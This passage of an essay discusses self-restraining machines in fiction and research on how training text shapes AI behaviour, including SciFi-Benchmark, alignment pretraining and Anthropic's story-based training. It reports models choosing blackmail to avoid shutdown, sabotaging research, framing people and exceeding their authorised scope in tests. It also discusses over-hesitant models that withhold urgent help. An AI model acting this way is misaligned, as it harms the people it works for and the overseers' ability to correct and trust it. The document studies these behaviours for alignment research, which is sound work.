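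Asking the person who made the exception is of limited help, because someone engaged in special pleading feels that they have a good reason. McEwan lists special pleading and self-persuasion among the defects that disrupt people's moral codes. The real Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what they will do. A machine that learned every law of human behaviour could therefore predict Miranda's lie without knowing whether to help her conceal it.

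The objection therefore refutes the claim that exceptions are impossible to learn, but not the weaker claim that a machine can't learn them just by observing what people do. The machine would also need to know which of their exceptions people would still defend after thinking them over, and people may never agree about perjury like Miranda's.

Adam could have handled this uncertainty much better without resolving it. He could have told Miranda that he meant to go to the police and given her time to confess, and he could have asked the couple about the charities before donating. But a machine that defers has to choose whom to defer to, and the person present is not always the right choice. Leaving the whole decision to Miranda would have been a poor solution because she had the most to lose and Gorringe also had a claim to a fair verdict.

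Xu and Zhou (2025), in *Rewriting the Human*, blame the androids for failing to grasp moral ambiguity and the humans for being too arrogant to understand how the androids choose. This seems a fair reading of Charlie, who objects that Adam imposed a decision on other people without consulting them. Charlie then picks up the hammer and hits Adam with it.

McEwan also has an explanation that recalls Chiang's digients. The Modern Novel's *Machines Like Me* notes that, according to Turing, children learn through play and the androids never had the chance. In his talk, McEwan said that Adam's learning systems are far worse than those of the four-year-old Mark. A child spends years telling small lies and finding out which ones upset people, when little depends on the answer. Adam, who arrives as an adult with access to court records and another person's money, has to learn this in a few months.

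Charlie destroys Adam before anyone can find out whether Adam would have despaired too. Adam's gift to charity may have come during the short, hopeful period that Turing describes.

### The operating systems in *Her*

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the machines leave without obvious despair. Theodore, a lonely man, buys an operating system that talks to him and names herself Samantha. They fall in love. She and other operating systems later write an upgrade that lets them think without depending on matter. They don't seem to share Salib's worry about successors.

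In the film *Her* (2013), Theodore asks Samantha, his operating system, whether she talks to anyone else while she talks to him. She is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together. Samantha compares her life with Theodore to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost endless. She says she still loves him but can't live in his book any more.

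In *Her*, Jonze never says how much faster Samantha thinks than Theodore. If she thought ten thousand times faster, a two-second pause in his speech would last about five and a half hours for her. But she already has other things to do during those pauses, and a mind that can hold thousands of conversations at once could presumably keep one more going with a tiny part of its attention.

Samantha could also have slowed down. She might have left Theodore a copy of herself that ran at his speed, and he would probably have accepted it gladly, since he was happy with her as she was in her first week. Perhaps she thinks that love from a small part of her mind would be a kind of deception, or that it would be wrong to make a copy of herself live at a speed she can't bear. She doesn't mention either reason, though both would be respectable grounds for refusing.

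By her own account, Samantha leaves Theodore in *Her* because she has outgrown the relationship. She leaves gently, explaining herself, letting him say goodbye, and telling him to come and find her if he ever gets to where she is going. This isn't restraint, because she could have done all of this even if leaving had been very bad for him. Her kindness shows that she cares about his feelings, but she may not have considered his interests when she decided to go.

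Samantha's departure could have counted as self-restraint if she had left for a different reason. Theodore's former wife has told him that he is dating a computer because he can't cope with real emotions. If Samantha had come to agree, and had left so that he would spend more time with people, she would have been acting much like Asimov's Machines, which left because people relied on them too heavily. In the last scene, Theodore does turn to a person, sitting on a roof with his friend Amy, who has lost her own operating system. They may both be better off, but the operating systems did not leave for that reason.

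### Restraint, despair and boredom

A machine that holds back out of restraint has to consider other people's interests to decide what to give up and when to stop holding back. A machine can despair or get bored without considering them. Turing's androids grieve over poverty and disease, perhaps sincerely, but destroying themselves doesn't help the poor, while Adam's donations at least reached someone.

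This isn't a reason to blame the androids. If they can suffer, they may have as much right to escape as a person would, and the Eves in Riyadh owed their owners nothing. Their choice may even have involved some restraint. Kopka and Schaffeld quote Adam's suggestion that human suffering might end only if humanity died out. An android that reached the same conclusion in despair, and had already disabled its off switch, could have attacked its owner. The two Eves harmed only themselves, perhaps because they refused to hurt people, or perhaps because Asimov's Laws, which their makers seem to have drawn on, left them no other way to escape.

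Nobody in *Machines Like Me* can tell why the androids shut themselves down. Turing guesses from their owners' reports, and Charlie has only Turing's guess. In *Her*, Theodore knows more because Samantha gives him a reason for leaving, but he cannot check it. A machine that had tired of him might tactfully give much the same reason as one that believed itself bad for him.

The people left behind still have to decide whether to build another machine. If the machines left because they were harming people, a replacement would do the same harm. If they left out of boredom, a slower model might be content to stay. If they left out of despair, their makers would put a new mind through the same misery unless people changed how they behave.

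## What such stories show, and what language models learn from them

An author who gives a machine unlimited power has trouble finding anything for the other characters to do. If the Minds had dealt with the cruel empire by themselves, Gurgeh would have had no part in the story. Williamson's humanoids do use all their power, and the story ends once they have won, with Underhill sitting with his hands folded. A sceptic might say that fictional machines hold back because plots need them to, and that authors think of a motive afterwards. If so, we could learn something from the stories about how writers work, but nothing about how a powerful machine would behave.

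### Restraint for the sake of the plot

To know what a much cleverer mind would do next, an author would have to be that clever. Vernor Vinge met this difficulty early in his career. After publishing a story about a chimpanzee with computer-boosted intelligence, he offered the editor John W. Campbell a sequel in which a human being gets the same treatment. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that authors who tried to extrapolate honestly from technology kept coming up against a wall they couldn't see past. The slow region of the galaxy in *A Fire Upon the Deep* avoids the problem by giving him characters whose thoughts he can follow. Lem avoided it by having Golem simplify its lectures for a human audience and then fall silent.

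In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom described a related problem, which he called "good-story bias". People judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, and these favour futures that make good stories. Hardly any films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or a fight, so audiences may think this less likely than it is. A machine that kills everybody within hours also makes a poor story, and so does one that quietly does its job well. A machine that could take over but hesitates makes a much better one. People who read a lot of this fiction may therefore overestimate how often a powerful machine would hesitate.

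Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked at about 300 works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope machines will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear they will then lose interest in one another. They hope for power over their enemies, but fear the machines will rebel. Cave and Dihal argue that each hope can turn into its fear, and that much depends on whether people stay in control.

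This scheme has no separate category for a machine that could rule people but declines to. Such a machine usually appears when a hope is turning into a fear. Asimov's Machines, for example, give people an easy life, then leave when they decide that this ease is making people dependent.

Counting the restrained machines in fiction therefore reveals little about real ones. If writers would have made their machines restrained regardless of how real machines would behave, more such stories don't add evidence.

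A story can still show that a rule is faulty by describing one case, however unlikely, that the rule allows and nobody would accept. A reader can compare the Prime Directive with what happens to Underhill and see that the directive's wording allows it. Williamson's reasons for wanting the humanoids to win don't affect this.

The reader has to check that the disaster follows from the rule, because an author can also cause one by leaving something out. Caroline's case against Prime Intellect is weaker than Williamson's against the Directive because the machine could have refused to supply the fatal pleasure, and nobody in the novel mentions that option. A story in which a rule works well proves even less, because the author chose the situations in which the rule was applied.

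### A benchmark made from science fiction

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) collected such cases in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical decision, and it listed 824 films, television series, novels and other books, including 95 scientific ones. For each work, the model recalled the important decisions, described the situation from the machine's point of view, gave the machine's choice and invented alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

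The model worked from memory, without the texts, and made mistakes. In its version of *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet launches nuclear missiles to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues argue that these mistakes don't matter much, because the misremembered stories still present dilemmas.

Three people then judged 264 of the answers, which belonged to 51 questions from six works: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), Asimov's "Runaround" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't fiction. The main results use only the 189 answers on which all the judges agreed.

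| Who or what decided | Agreement with the judges |
|---|---|
| The machines in the original works | 21.2% |
| Random answers | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, without written principles | 79.4% |
| Gemini with the principle "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws after one round of revision by a model | 95.8% |

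The first figure covers a handful of famous disasters, so it is weak evidence about the other 818 works. Sermanet and colleagues point out that the comparison between Gemini with and without principles is also uneven. Without principles, the model had to classify an answer as desirable or undesirable, whereas with them it only had to check whether the answer broke a rule, which is usually easier.

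The Three Laws may have done well because the judges' unanimous answers were mostly about obvious matters, such as whether to turn people into paperclips. Asimov spent decades showing how the laws fail, but few of his plots depend on anything so obvious. "Do what is best for humanity" did equally well although it leaves nearly everything open, so the model must have supplied most of the content itself.

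Sermanet and colleagues also told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. Its agreement with the judges then fell to 23.3 per cent without principles and to 45.0 per cent with the revised Three Laws. The best result, 92.3 per cent, came from 128 rules that a model had drawn from science fiction and revised ten times. These rules total more than 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, whereas Sledge's Prime Directive is one line long. A short rule seems to be enough if the machine already understands what people mean by it; otherwise, very long ones help.

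One rule drawn from *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, forbade violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. Even a reader who doesn't believe in Čapek's robots can see that this was a bad rule, because a robot that felt threatened could use the exception to justify almost anything. The revised rule forbids self-defence that puts a human at any risk.

Some of the alternatives the model invented show restraint. The paperclip machine can halt its operations and ask its makers whether its actions are ethical, and Skynet can hold back its missiles and consult human experts. The judges all approved of these alternatives, and so did Gemini when given a set of rules. This only weakly supports deference, since almost any alternative is better than nuclear war.

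A language model also sorted the bad decisions in 783 of the works by cause. Misread instructions accounted for 14.8 per cent of them, conflicting goals for 11.9 per cent, self-preservation for 5.1 per cent and a lack of empathy for only 0.5 per cent. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that the most common cause, misread instructions, is unrealistic because current models understand what people mean. They suggest that a machine that misunderstood its orders as badly as the paperclip machine would be unlikely to have broad power.

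That conclusion goes too far. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise the answer people prefer. A model can recognise that answer and still do something else, as Claude 4 presumably did when it resorted to blackmail.

### What models learn from text about AI

Language models learn from stories as well as about them. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. *Midtraining* is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text. In *post-training*, the model's makers teach it to behave as a helpful assistant.

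*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) examines what BERT, an early Google model, learned from novels. It compares a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia and fiction with one trained only on Wikipedia, and looks for the passages where training on fiction helped most in guessing missing words. Many of these passages suggest that BERT used fiction to learn about characters. A later model has to play a character, the AI assistant, and its training data includes a great deal about how AIs behave.

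*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reading matters by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One learned from ordinary internet text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of generated documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's. They imitated research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

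The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive people. One question comes from the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans its successor. The model has to say whether it would make its successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model itself.

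The generated documents covered situations only from the questions that came from articles and similar sources. The researchers kept back the textbook questions to test whether the lesson would carry over to them.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
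| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about good AIs had a much larger effect than training on documents about bad ones. It also worked better than removing discussion of AI from the training text, perhaps because many of the documents showed an AI considering the bad action and explaining why it chose otherwise. Post-training narrowed the gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on good examples from 36 points to 25. After post-training, when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent.

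The models were small and answered questions with two options, and Tice and colleagues could train each version only once. The documents also closely resembled the test, with an average of more than 2,800 good examples for each article question.

Fiction alone did much worse than the documents. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried two sets of stories. The first was 5,219 out-of-copyright stories that a model had rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The second was 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being with a made-up label. Tice and colleagues suggest that stories spend many of their words on scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a fictional AI's kindness to a decision about its own shutdown. The second set helped somewhat when they asked the model to act as the virtuous being, so the model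 had learned something about that character without applying it to AI assistants.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested 230,000 of the same good documents and, separately, 230,000 of the bad ones as training data for a more capable model similar to its o4-mini. The model then received training in maths, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. On the original questions, the results were in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In most conversation tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both did at least as well as no documents. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better. When the model had to carry out tasks, there was no clear difference on average.

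OpenAI's tentative explanation is that reading about AI misconduct of any kind makes the subject more prominent for the model, so that later training has more to build on. If that is right, a story's subject may matter more than its moral. OpenAI also warns that 340 million tokens may have been too little text. (A token is a word or part of one.)

It is also unclear when in training a model should see such material. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents near the end of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of a model's training data. Models trained on these reflections from the beginning handled unfamiliar moral dilemmas better than models trained on them only at the end, by 19 percentage points in the larger experiment. Adding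 the reflections at the end was enough for models to resist users who try to trick them into helping with something harmful. Perhaps models take longer to learn values that have to work in unfamiliar situations.

### Anthropic's stories

Anthropic has used stories on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's blackmail in a test to safety training that consisted largely of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared the model to act by itself with access to email. The paper argues that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI character would do. In a related test of whether the AI would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

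They therefore had a model write stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values Claude should have. The main set contained about 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens. Many are about ordinary difficult conversations, and none are specifically about blackmail. The narration describes the AI's reasons and inner state as it sets a boundary, deals with self-criticism or stays calm with a difficult user.

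The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on the stories and other documents about the constitution, then briefly on general conversations. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using the documents alone. In a larger experiment, the documents and stories together cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

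Kutasov and colleagues don't know which part of the stories produced the effect. They believe that the attention to psychological health helped, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have helped as much. A model trained on 12,000 stories with no ethical content would have been a useful comparison, because the model trained on the original stories was also trained on more text than the model without them.

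They also got striking results without stories. These experiments started with Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged results across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
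| More examples with explanations (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI helps the user think it through. The AI itself faces no temptation, so these conversations resemble the tests much less than the other examples do, but they worked as well with a small fraction of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and misconduct rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution.

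These figures don't show how much better advice is than fiction, because the models and tests differed. The stories, which used far more text than the advice, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one test of a model without post-training. The advice was given to a finished model that began at 22 per cent across three tests.

The examples with and without explanations are easier to compare, because the AI resisted the temptation in both sets. The model learned much more when the AI also said why. A story can give the reason through narration, even if the character never says it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended values can also change what it learns later. Two models given identical further training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents.

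Methods other than stories can also produce such improvements. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial conduct in realistic situations and reported gains on dozens of other tests.

### Whether science fiction is to blame

When Anthropic published this research, it said that Claude's blackmail had come from internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". News reports blamed fiction, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek about 80 per cent. Models from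 five companies may have behaved alike because they were trained on the same internet text, but the companies also use similar training methods, and the models all faced the same scenario.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a forum post, disputes the explanation. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. The post's author offers two other explanations in the comments. The model may have drawn on stories about human blackmailers, such as a resentful employee, and on the scenario's heavy hints. Or its later training may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on thousands of stories about good AIs could have fixed the problem in either case, so the fact that it worked doesn't show what caused the problem.

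A commenter replied that if stories can correct a model's behavior even after its later training, then its pretraining text plausibly mattered too. This is a fair point, but it applies as much to novels about human blackmailers as to novels about robots.

The test itself resembled fiction, and readers of thrillers would expect the emails about a supervisor's affair to be used for blackmail. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". Its designers wanted a good story, and the test may have ended in blackmail because such stories usually do.

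The best evidence on the cause probably comes from models trained on very little text about AI. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing that text reduced bad choices on the article questions from 45 to 31 per cent, so about two thirds of the bad choices remained. The models were small and weren't given a blackmail test, and the researchers removed factual discussion along with fiction.

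SciFi-Benchmark also gives some reason to doubt that science fiction is mainly about machines trying to survive. In it, a language model attributed almost three times as many bad decisions to misread instructions as to self-preservation. But this tally gives decisions in a forgotten novel the same weight as Skynet's, and people write far more about Skynet online.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* also argues that if a company knows fiction about murderous computers is dangerous to train on and uses it anyway, the company is responsible. Most people who wrote such fiction had no idea that anyone would train AI systems on their books. The author would weakly favour leaving fiction about psychotic machines out of training data but would keep the arguments about why AI might be dangerous. A machine much cleverer than people would notice that power is useful without having read it anywhere.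 If so, changing what a model reads is a more promising remedy for today's models than for the ones that worried Bostrom.

### The missing experiment

All these studies are about good conduct in general. None tests whether stories of self-limitation make a model more likely to limit itself.

Some come close. Since Tice and colleagues asked about gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, many of their documents must show an AI turning down power or letting people switch it off. Before Kutasov and colleagues increased the amount of text, their most effective examples came from a model instructed to defer to humans by admitting uncertainty and letting them make the final decision. The model was also instructed to be open, follow established rules and oppose deception, so the effect of deference alone is unclear. After the training in giving advice, Claude considered blackmail in the original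 scenario but decided to accept its shutdown because the company had made the decision properly. It was accepting a limit set by someone else, whereas self-limitation would require it to hold back without being told to.

Researchers can aim training text at a single value. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses generated documents to target compassion towards animals. Researchers could also generate thousands of stories in which an AI slows down because it isn't sure what people want, and compare the effects of training on them with those of equally long stories in which the AI is simply helpful. A third set, in which the AI slows down out of boredom or vanity, would show whether its reason makes a difference. *ARIA* wouldn't be a good model for the first set, because its AI has no doubt about what people want.

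The test would have to include cases in which waiting is wrong. A model that had learned only that good AIs hesitate might ask needless questions or withhold urgent help, as the humans in Conitzer's memoirs do when they keep building bridges while the ants die of disease. A better model would pause over the river when the answer was worth having, and go ahead when the town was short of water and it would learn nothing by waiting.

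*Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, suggests that models can learn this kind of condition. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until somebody insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in less than 1 per cent of the rude conversations. A model could perhaps also learn from stories to hold back when it is unsure.

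The same study found that models also pick up attitudes that no character states. In some stories, the adviser gives good help with spreadsheets, but his body language hints that he dislikes them. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. An author who wanted to teach restraint would therefore have to be careful about tone, because a model trained on stories about a machine that holds back resentfully might also learn the resentment.

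Who the character is also matters. In further experiments, helpful and dismissive characters each had a harmless quirk, such as bringing up bees or crows, and the assistant copied the helpful characters' quirks more often. It also copied more from characters at universities such as Yale and Cambridge than from similar characters at less famous ones, although the universities played no part in the plots. All the characters were human, so the finding may not apply to fictional machines. If it does, Mosscap, who is kind and curious, would probably influence an assistant more than Golem, which talks down to its audience.

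In 2026, people imposed or proposed the limits on real AI systems, and none of the reports cited here describes a model that asked to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in new ways when staff used it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could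 soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the company means it and thinks a slowdown is impossible anyway.
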